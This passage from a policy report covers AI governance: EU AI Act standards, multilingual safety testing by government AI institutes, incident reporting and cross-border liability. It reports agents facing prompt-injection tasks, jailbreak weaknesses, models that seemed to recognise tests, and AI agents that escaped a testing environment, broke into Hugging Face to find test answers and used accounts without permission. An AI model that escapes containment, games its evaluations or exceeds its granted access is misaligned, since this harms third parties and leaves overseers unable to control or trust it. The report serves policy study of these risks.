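By late October 2026, the only harmonised standard in place for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard covers a company's procedures for developing and documenting its systems, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in saying that it "changes everything". The hiring company can use it to show that it has a process for testing accuracy, but not that its software is accurate enough.

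The remaining standards were still in development. The table combines the status list in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) with later information:

| Subject | Stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In legal effect since October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Consultation until 30 July 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Risk management | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
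| Logging | Consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Taxonomy | Consultation until 16 July 2026 |
| Computer vision | Comments under review in July 2026, before a new vote |
| Bias; data quality and governance | Consultation expected in September 2026 |

The January date that CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives for cybersecurity is already later than the two organisations' own target. The quality management draft went out for consultation in late 2025 and took about a year to gain legal effect. If the drafts on bias and data take as long, companies will have them in the autumn of 2027, at most a few months before the hiring rules apply. Danish Standards' list included no standard devoted to accuracy. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead points developers to a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

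### Whether poorer states gain from borrowed standards

The EU, with paid officials and subsidised experts, took 41 months from its first request to bring one standard into legal effect. A small ministry could not repeat that work, which is the best argument for borrowing international standards. The main international bodies issued more than 7,000 standards in 2024, according to the World Bank's *International standards proliferate reshaping global economy* (2025). The bank advises countries at low levels of development to adapt international standards to local conditions, and to take a larger part in writing them as they develop. A government can recommend a borrowed standard or make it compulsory, and a local company that follows it may find it easier to sell abroad.

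The World Bank warns that poorer countries risk costly technological lock-in and less freedom to set their own policies unless they have more say in drafting standards, according to Down To Earth's *Global standards drive trade but widen gap between rich and poor countries*. Standards bodies also charge for their documents, and foreign assessors charge foreign prices. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The ruling may make those European texts cheaper to consult, but it does not apply to ISO standards in general.

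The EU's own behaviour supports the critics. The Commission considered whether companies could meet the AI Act's quality management duty by using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing and widely known international standard for managing AI. It decided that they could not, because the standard and the Act differ in their purpose and in how they define risk. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice are those of the organisation using the standard. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A hiring company could manage threats to its own sales well and still treat applicants unfairly. The EU had the resources to write a replacement, but a poorer state that found the same mismatch would probably have to accept it.

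How much a country loses by borrowing another's technical standards depends on the subject. Standards for vocabulary, record-keeping and much of cybersecurity involve few choices that ought to differ between countries, so a state can adopt them almost unchanged. Bias standards need more adaptation because national law and history determine which groups need protection, and a European test may omit caste or regional origin. For hiring software, a state could borrow the method for counting missed candidates, then set its own limit on how many the software may miss and require results from local applicants. It would need a few people who understand the test well enough to choose that limit, far fewer than it would take to write the standard. Without them, the state would in practice be accepting limits chosen for another labour market.

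## Testing AI models in countries that did not build them

A country that adopts a standard written elsewhere still has to find out how a model behaves among its own people. Suppose an East African government wants to know whether a popular foreign chatbot would help criminals steal through mobile money, the phone accounts many people there use instead of banks. In one common fraud, the thief sends a fake payment notice, then phones the victim and asks for the "mistaken" payment back. If the developer's safety tests cover only English-language bank fraud, the government needs its own evaluation.

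### An evaluation from start to finish

Choosing which risk to test requires investigators more than engineers. Police and mobile-money companies know which scams are common, and testers can turn one of these scams into a measurable question, such as how often the model writes a usable fake notice when asked in Kiswahili. This stage needs almost no computing power and nothing from the developer.

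The testers then need access to the model. An ordinary account lets them ask questions, but a lawyer should read the terms of use, which may forbid attempts to draw out harmful answers. Any further access requires the developer's consent or a legal power to demand it.

To build the test, native speakers might write 300 harmful requests, some openly criminal and some disguised, for instance as film dialogue. They would add innocent requests, such as a bank asking for help with a fraud warning, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. They would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. Keeping the questions private is safer because, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns, models can memorise published test answers during training.

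To run the test, the team might put 300 requests to two models in two languages, five times each. One engineer can automate the resulting 6,000 conversations. The models run on the developer's machines, but the developer has to keep the team's account open and disclose the model's version.

Judging the answers takes far more labour. If two native speakers each spend three minutes on every conversation, the work takes 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person. So testers often use another AI model as a judge and have people check a sample of its judgments. Running the judge takes some computing power, usually rented, and the people checking it need to know both the language and the crime.

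Someone must finally decide what the result permits. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If a model refuses all of n independent requests, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, it could still help with up to about 1% of similar requests. If criminals made 100,000 of them, that would be up to 1,000 successes, and the test provides little evidence about requests of a different kind. An official with legal advice then has to decide whether to warn the public, demand a correction or limit government purchases. That decision needs no computing power, but a correction needs the developer's cooperation unless the law can compel it.

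### What each kind of access reveals

How much the testers can learn depends on how they reach the model.

| Access | What testers can learn | What stays hidden | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the finished product answers, including its filters | Why it fails, and how it behaves without the filters | An account and a budget |
| Deeper access from the developer | Behaviour before release or without filters, and signs of deception in the model's internal activations | Anything the developer leaves out | An agreement or legal power, specialists and secure facilities |
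| Open weights | Internal workings, and how easily further training removes the safeguards | Usually the training data, and any filters that companies add to their own products | Engineers and their own or rented computing power |

Open weights also let a tester repeat the same test years later, when a closed model may no longer be available. The cost of testing depends largely on the model's size. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, which fits on one AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes, so its weights alone need at least 11 such chips. Compressed versions need less memory but may behave differently.

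*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. It defines independence as having three parts: testers can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, they can run and repeat the tests, and they can keep the work going. A tester may have one of these without the others.

Researchers in Barcelona needed only a single consumer graphics card to adapt an ultrasound model to scans from five African countries, so computing power was not always the obstacle. Ten people from African institutions are listed as co-authors for collecting the images, but all the analysis took place in Spain.

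Reliance on a developer's goodwill was a more persistent problem. An African research community designed Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages. The team tested OpenAI's models with free credits from the company, where several of Uhura's co-authors worked. It published its results independently, but it could not have continued if OpenAI had withdrawn access. None of the access programmes that Adan and colleagues reviewed renews automatically, and none of the 12 projects documents access to a closed model's internals or to a pre-release version. The projects' findings therefore came too late to affect the models' release.

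Only two of the 12 projects reached a high level of independence, and both controlled their own resources as well as the design of their tests. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this link between resources and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But the cases show that a team can design a good test and still be unable to repeat it.

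### Five government testers

AI safety institutes are more likely to last because governments fund them, but their resources vary widely. Japan's institute, part of a government technology agency, has about 23 staff, less than a tenth as many as the UK's AI Security Institute. Singapore's is based at a university and receives S$10 million a year. Kenya's has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power.

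The US body has a small budget, although the US has the most frontier developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The body has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026. It has no permanent head, and two former officials said the government had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over its findings, though others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and prominence.

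CAISSI has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. It still publishes work on methods. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST, the centre's parent institute, requests public comment on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. A House committee approved a bill in June that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis could make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not by itself protect the centre's findings from political pressure.

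| Institute | Staff | Yearly budget | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 250 in 2025 | About $80 million, inferred from the US comparison | By agreement with developers |
| United States | No figure given | $10 million | By agreement with developers |
| Singapore | About 12 credited on each of two joint tests | S$10 million | Ran models in all three joint tests |
| Japan | About 23 | No figure given | Ran models in one joint test |
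| Kenya | About four credited on each of two joint tests | No figure given | No recorded model runs in joint tests |

None of the five appears to have the power to make a developer hand over a model, unlike the EU's AI Office. A US executive order of June 2026 comes closest, but it is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that participating developers are to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The order applies to models whose ability to carry out cyberattacks passes a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so outsiders cannot catch a mistake. A foreign government would also find the result hard to use because it cannot see the threshold.

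### The network and its joint tests

Most of these institutes are too small to cover many risks alone, so they cooperate through a network. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network as having refocused on the science behind evaluation.

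The network can compare methods but cannot order a developer to do anything. Its members also have national aims. NIST (2026) states that the US centre will use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests as well as for good measurement. These two aims may conflict if a shared method makes American models look unsafe.

The members had published three joint tests by October 2026:

| Date | Models | Languages | Test | Result |
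|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one part | Three existing benchmarks | Much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili on a knowledge test |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 10 | 699 requests covering five kinds of harm | Acceptable answers: 85.1% and 73.7% on average |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models | 9 | 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Safe outcomes: about 46% and 23% on average |

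The second and third exercises also had separate cybersecurity parts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages, and another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable. The participating institutes then had people check the answers in their own languages.

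The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but on privacy, English scored below the best other language by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts. The two models differed by up to 31 points on the same kind of harm in Kiswahili, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another.

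People and the automated judge disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Often the model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful advice anyway, which the judge accepted. If the two disagree on a share d of the answers, the proportions they mark as unsafe can differ by at most d:

|unsafe according to the judge − unsafe according to people| ≤ d

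If the judge disagrees with people in 15% of cases, a model that people find unsafe in 20% of cases could score anywhere from 5% to 35%. A lenient judge would give a score at the lower end, so the model could pass a regulator's limit of, say, 10%.

### When the model can act

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that can use tools to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents received simulated tools, such as a program for sending money, and three kinds of task. Some tasks were plainly criminal. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or website contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were harmless but ambiguous, such as a request to send private information when two recipients had the same name.

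The pass rates varied by language from about 33% to 57% for the larger model and from 14% to 35% for the smaller one. An agent could fail by doing harm, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to complete an ambiguous one for technical reasons. In English, such breakdowns affected about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each model did each task only once in each language, and with 156 tasks the 95% margin of error around a rate of 46% is about eight points. English led with the larger model but not with the smaller one. The results therefore provide weaker support for a ranking of languages than for the general finding that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

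Automated judging was also less reliable for agents. Depending on the language, one judge's verdicts differed from people's on 15 to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23 to 41%. In most categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the earlier chatbot test, six languages had more than 5% disagreement, and Kiswahili was not one of them. A country therefore can't assume that a judge that worked for its language on one test will work on another.

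The human judgments had weaknesses too. In the chatbot test, most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. In the agent test, annotators disagreed over whether it was harmful to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

### Why translation misses local harm

One fraud task in the agent test asked the model to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number. Even a perfect Kiswahili translation of the task would still be about an American document. A model that refused it could still write a convincing fake mobile-money notice. To find that failure, a tester has to know that the scam exists, how people phrase such messages and which details make victims believe them.

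Translation can also make a test invalid. One request in the chatbot test was meant to check whether a model would help violate the copyright of a work by T.S. Eliot. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user was not a violation. English names left in a translated prompt mixed the languages and made the tests less effective. In the agent test, the teams also had to translate parts of the software tools, and a name changed in the task but not in the tool could make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

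Models may also behave differently in languages in which they had little training. One model answered a Telugu question about a man in Yokohama with an incoherent account of a film star, then switched to English and described the actor Reese Witherspoon. Such an answer is hard to classify as safe or unsafe. A low rate of harmful answers in a language may mean only that the model writes the language badly, and the next version could be more dangerous if it is more fluent.

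Kenya's institute addressed part of this problem by writing ten new tasks for the agent exercise on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. According to Adan and colleagues, these tasks brought regional risks into the test. But Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design without leading a part of the exercise, and Kenya's was the only one of them with no record of running a model.

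Income does not fully explain this division of work, since Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs in any of the exercises either. Each institute may have chosen its role. Members that ran tests also may not have designed them. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the agent exercise, but Adan and colleagues do not list it as having designed any of them.

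### What the strongest institutes cannot see

Even a well-funded institute depends on the company whose models it tests. According to the UN panel, developers largely design the methods for testing their own models. They also set their own thresholds for restricting a release, with no standard evaluation or outside verification. An institute with early access may not know that the company has a more capable version, or that an internal test went badly. A legal duty to disclose would help, but officials would still need to know enough to ask for the right documents.

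Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they would with real users. In the agent exercise, agents appeared to recognise the simulation in at least two English tasks with one model and five with the other. These cases make good results harder to trust, although the artificial tools explained much of the recognition and the cases don't prove that the models were hiding anything. More realistic tests, access to internal activations and monitoring after release could all help, but the first two are expensive and monitoring detects harm only after people have used the model.

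Some tests have also become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one, so testers must keep writing new tests. Sharing them publicly saves effort, but it also lets developers train models on the questions, which may make the tests less useful. The network, for example, put the data sets from its chatbot test on a public website, where both small institutes repeating the work and developers training models can use them. A group of institutes could publish its methods and some examples while sharing the remaining questions only among its members.

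### Who should do the testing

There is a strong case for having a few institutes test the most dangerous capabilities on behalf of all countries. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks may require secret information, secure rooms and a version of the model without its filters. A developer could host three teams under those conditions but hardly one from each of 193 countries, and each extra copy of a test or model could leak. Most countries also have little capacity for such testing. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in institutions. They recommend coordinating evaluations so countries can compare results.

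Shared work could also carry more authority. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, as proof that countries can build scientific infrastructure together. Finlay proposes strengthening the network and linking its work to the UN panel.

Relying on a few institutes is a serious risk. Any country that had depended on the US centre's reports would have lost them when the centre stopped publishing. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* adds that methods from a handful of countries do not always capture how systems perform elsewhere. It recommends a federated network and suggests that regional capacity may be worth more than isolated national institutes.

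Language makes it difficult to strictly separate global from local testing. A person anywhere can translate a dangerous request into Kiswahili and translate the answer back. If a model's safeguards are weaker in Kiswahili, every country is at risk, so institutes that test for catastrophic misuse need Kiswahili speakers. They could hire some, but people who live where the language is spoken and know the local crimes are more likely to notice what a written test leaves out.

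A few well-equipped institutes can still test models for dangerous capabilities, while each country uses a far smaller team to test for harms to its own people. A mobile-money evaluation, for example, needs a fraud investigator, an engineer, a part-time lawyer and a few native speakers, and neighbouring countries with a common language could split much of the cost. The testers would also learn enough to question results from abroad.

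A local testing team would need rights as well as funding. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint test should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests they helped build. Under these conditions, the leading institutes would lose some control, and a weak team could publish a mistaken result. Outside review can correct a mistake, but it can't replace a test that a local team couldn't repeat because the developer had closed the team's account.

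## Reporting AI incidents and responding across borders

Testing before release finds only some of a model's faults, and tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, models broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills. Qiao and colleagues define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property.

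### From detection to compensation

| Stage | Who acts | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Victim, user, developer or outside researcher | Activity logs and people who recognise unusual behaviour |
| Classification | Developer or regulator | A clear threshold and enough facts to apply it |
| Notification | Developer or victim | A named authority and a secure channel |
| Sharing with other states | National authority | Contacts abroad and agreements on confidentiality |
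| Containment | Whoever controls the model or the affected machines | The technical means and legal power to shut them down |
| Repair | Developer, software makers and victim | Knowledge of the cause |
| Compensation | Courts, insurers or a fund | Proof of the damage and a responsible party within reach |

The order of these steps varies, since a victim usually tries to contain an attack before anyone classifies it. But a gap in the early steps is hard to make up for later. If a hospital keeps its logs for seven days and discovers an AI agent's changes to patient records ten days after they were made, it can restore the records from a backup but may never be able to prove who owes it compensation.

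### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's later analysis dates the intrusion to 9–13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Staff detected it that week with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts. They shut the intruder out, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

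Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to reconstruct the attack. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. A ministry or hospital without such machines and the engineers to run them would have had to work much more slowly or send its logs to a contractor.

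OpenAI discovered its own involvement separately. A security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, and a day later they connected it to Hugging Face. The company notified Hugging Face and made its role public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable research prototype. Both were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full hacking ability, and they had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

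In late May, about eight weeks before the alert, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages, and the company resumed testing after repairs. OpenAI had logs, money and excellent engineers, but it failed to notify the right people internally.

After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and reported a software flaw to the program's maker. It also began notifying the owners of four other services where the models had used accounts without permission. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour. Before those reviews appeared, almost everything known about the case came from the company responsible for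 it, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance observed in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*.

### What the authorities could do

The police were the first authorities to hear of the intrusion. They can collect evidence and question witnesses, but hacking offences usually require that a person intended to break in. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

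In the United States, OpenAI may not have had to report the intrusion. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share one definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, that this happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and that it show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face case may meet some of these conditions but arguably not all. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would need the results of an investigation to know whether a report was due. Even when a report is mandatory, it has to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

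OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. This is consistent with Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the break-in from a blog post, if the formal report came afterwards. The office could do little with the report because its enforcement powers began on 2 August, as Stan pointed out, almost three weeks after the intrusion ended.

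### The Commission's questions

In late August, the Commission included cybersecurity in its first questions to developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for the companies "to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

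By then a second company, Anthropic, had disclosed that one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the Commission's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since. It asked, too, about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

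In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's exemption for testing before release. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. The Commission can argue that the attack hit a real company and that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. OpenAI can answer that the unreleased prototype did most of the damage. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal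 research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future ones may not be. An escape involving only unreleased models would be harder to bring under the Act, although such models may be the most capable a company has.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but *AI Act incident notification* points out that the definition refers to systems, not models.

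Two other OpenAI cases fall near the threshold. In one, the company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and posted roughly 18,000 messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nobody has shown measurable harm. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to people, property or the environment, but it has no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without doing damage. Regnier, the spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki but would not say when. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that the company had not reported it, but Regnier's confirmation is probably the better evidence.

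In the other case, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI described the agents' tasks as harmless, could not confirm the attempted attack and filed no formal report. A strict reading of the law could support that decision, but it would let the company decide which of its own failures to report to the regulator.

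| Scheme | What it records | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Provider to the authority where the incident occurred | 2 to 15 days |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Developer to the AI Office | Without undue delay |
| OECD incident monitor | Incidents and hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm | Nobody has to report; the monitor draws on news coverage | None |
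| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Illegal content | Provider to the competent authorities | No fixed number of days |

The reporting duty for high-risk systems will matter in practice only once the postponed rules for those systems apply. It also suits sudden events better than gradual ones. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance for overlooking harm that accumulates from many small actions that each appear innocent.

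The OECD has also proposed a common reporting framework, which lists the details that reports in every country should include. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* names both the framework and the monitor as initiatives the EU seeks to align with. A common form would let a regulator in Nairobi compare its cases with those in Brussels, but both would still need to find the cases first.

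Few poorer countries have a scheme of their own. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The World Bank then classed China as an upper-middle-income country, but it is a poor model for Ghana or Bangladesh because it has a large AI industry and many regulators. Its rules also serve different aims, since illegal content in China includes some political speech. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

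### Why the safer country can look worse

The number of incidents on a country's record depends on how many occur, how many of those someone detects and how many of the detected ones meet the reporting threshold. If N is the true number, d the share detected and r the share of detected incidents that people report, the recorded number R is:

R = N × d × r

Suppose a well-equipped country has 100 AI incidents a year, detects 60% of them and reports 80% of those it detects, for a total of 48 reports. A second country has 400 incidents, detects 5% and reports 20% of those, for a total of 4. The first country appears twelve times as dangerous, although it has a quarter as many incidents. If investors or newspapers rank countries by such figures, governments have a reason not to look for incidents.

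Definitions can also distort the comparison. The OECD defines an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources. The same failure could therefore be a disaster in a country with one hospital network and a lesser event in a country with twenty. Counting is unreliable too. The OECD monitor, whose summaries are AI-generated and are not official OECD views, has at least two entries for the Hugging Face intrusion. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that no customer data was stolen, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds that four other platforms were breached and data was removed. Anyone counting entries would count this event twice and miss a fraud that no newspaper covered.

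A country can estimate how many AI incidents it misses by comparing two separate lists. If a regulator knows of 40 incidents, hospitals know of 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the true total is roughly 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, and the regulator has found about 40% of them. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. If both lists draw on the same news reports, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

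Even the best-equipped companies and regulators can miss incidents. Outside researchers discovered the wiki case, not OpenAI or the AI Office. A lack of recorded incidents in a country is therefore weak evidence of safety, and even weaker if nobody there is looking for them.

### Tracing the cause and reaching the company

Hugging Face knew in detail what the intruder had done, but not whose model it was, or even whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an open-weight one. OpenAI found the link in its own records. If it had not looked, or had kept quiet, the police would have needed evidence from servers they could not search without another firm's consent or a court order. A foreign state would first have to know which company to name, and would then usually have to request the evidence through the authorities of the country where that company is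 based, which can take months.

Even when the developer is known, the victim's state may have no leverage over it. A regulator can threaten to exclude a product from the national market, but a model being tested can attack an organisation in a country where its developer sells nothing. Hugging Face was prominent and had expertise, and OpenAI cooperated with it quickly, but a regional bank in a small country might have found only a loss it could not explain.

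Information from other governments could fill part of this gap. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU states to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, as Arnold and Llerena explain. A country without such an agreement, or without an office that can protect the files, depends on what companies publish. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), though it is unclear how they use the agreement. AI has no equivalent of the World Health Organization's rules, which require states to notify the organization of serious outbreaks.

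### Who pays for harm across borders

Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Most victims could not expect an answer to such a public request. Tran's 2026 paper, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines what the law could offer them. It cites an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not proceed, but it raised questions about which country's court should hear such a case and which law should apply.

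Tran draws on four fields that already deal with large or cross-border losses. Vaccine programmes can compensate people for serious side effects without requiring proof of negligence. Nuclear conventions make a plant's operator strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) and channel claims to that operator so that victims don't have to sue every supplier. Private insurance covers part of the damage, and states often cover losses above the insured amount. In financial crises, institutions such as the International Monetary Fund coordinate a fast response. Environmental damage is the least encouraging comparison, because it builds up slowly, has many causes and rarely seems urgent to governments.

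Tran draws on these fields for possible parts of a global system: strict liability, channelling, pooled compensation funds and other ways of sharing risk. Tran deliberately proposes no specific institution, judging the political and economic barriers to a binding agreement too high for now.

Those barriers are considerable. States that compete over AI have little reason to expose their own developers to foreign claims. Taxpayers have a reason to help cover the risks of vaccines, which benefit the public, but it is harder to justify spending public money on a chatbot company's losses. Countries also have different courts and insurance markets, and they award different amounts for the same injury. Strict liability could also discourage companies from reporting incidents, which the rest of the system depends on, because a company that reports an incident identifies itself as the one that must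 pay.

Channelling liability to the "operator" requires deciding who that is. In the attack on Hugging Face, it was clearly OpenAI, which was running the models. In Tran's case of the Southeast Asian medical chatbot, channelling claims to the American developer of the underlying model would make it pay for changes it never saw, while channelling them to the local firm could leave patients with a bankrupt defendant. A narrower agreement seems more achievable. It would make developers strictly liable for damage caused by models they run themselves, including during tests, and let foreign victims bring claims in the developers' home courts. Only the few states that host frontier developers would have to adopt it. To keep companies reporting, the agreement could reduce fines, but not compensation, for those that disclose incidents promptly.

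Victims who can't identify the developer would need a fund to compensate them. A levy of 0.1% on $50 billion of annual AI sales would raise $50 million, enough for 5,000 awards of $10,000 each. One failure causing $1 billion in losses would use up twenty years of contributions, so the fund would need a limit on payouts per incident or a government guarantee. Its staff would also have to distinguish losses caused by AI from those caused by ordinary computer failures, and claimants from countries without investigators would find it hardest to supply the evidence.

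## Checking that states keep their commitments

A state that limits its own AI industry loses sales or military strength at once, and benefits only if its rivals hold back too. If a government makes a developer delay a model for three months while a foreign competitor keeps training, the delay mainly helps the competitor. Before agreeing to such limits, a government will therefore want verification, which means checking by agreed methods that a state or company does what it has committed to do.

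Verification does not have to be perfect. Let g be what a state gains by secretly breaking a limit, q the probability that others find out, and L what the state then loses, for instance because everyone else abandons the limit too. Breaking the limit does not pay if:

q × L > g

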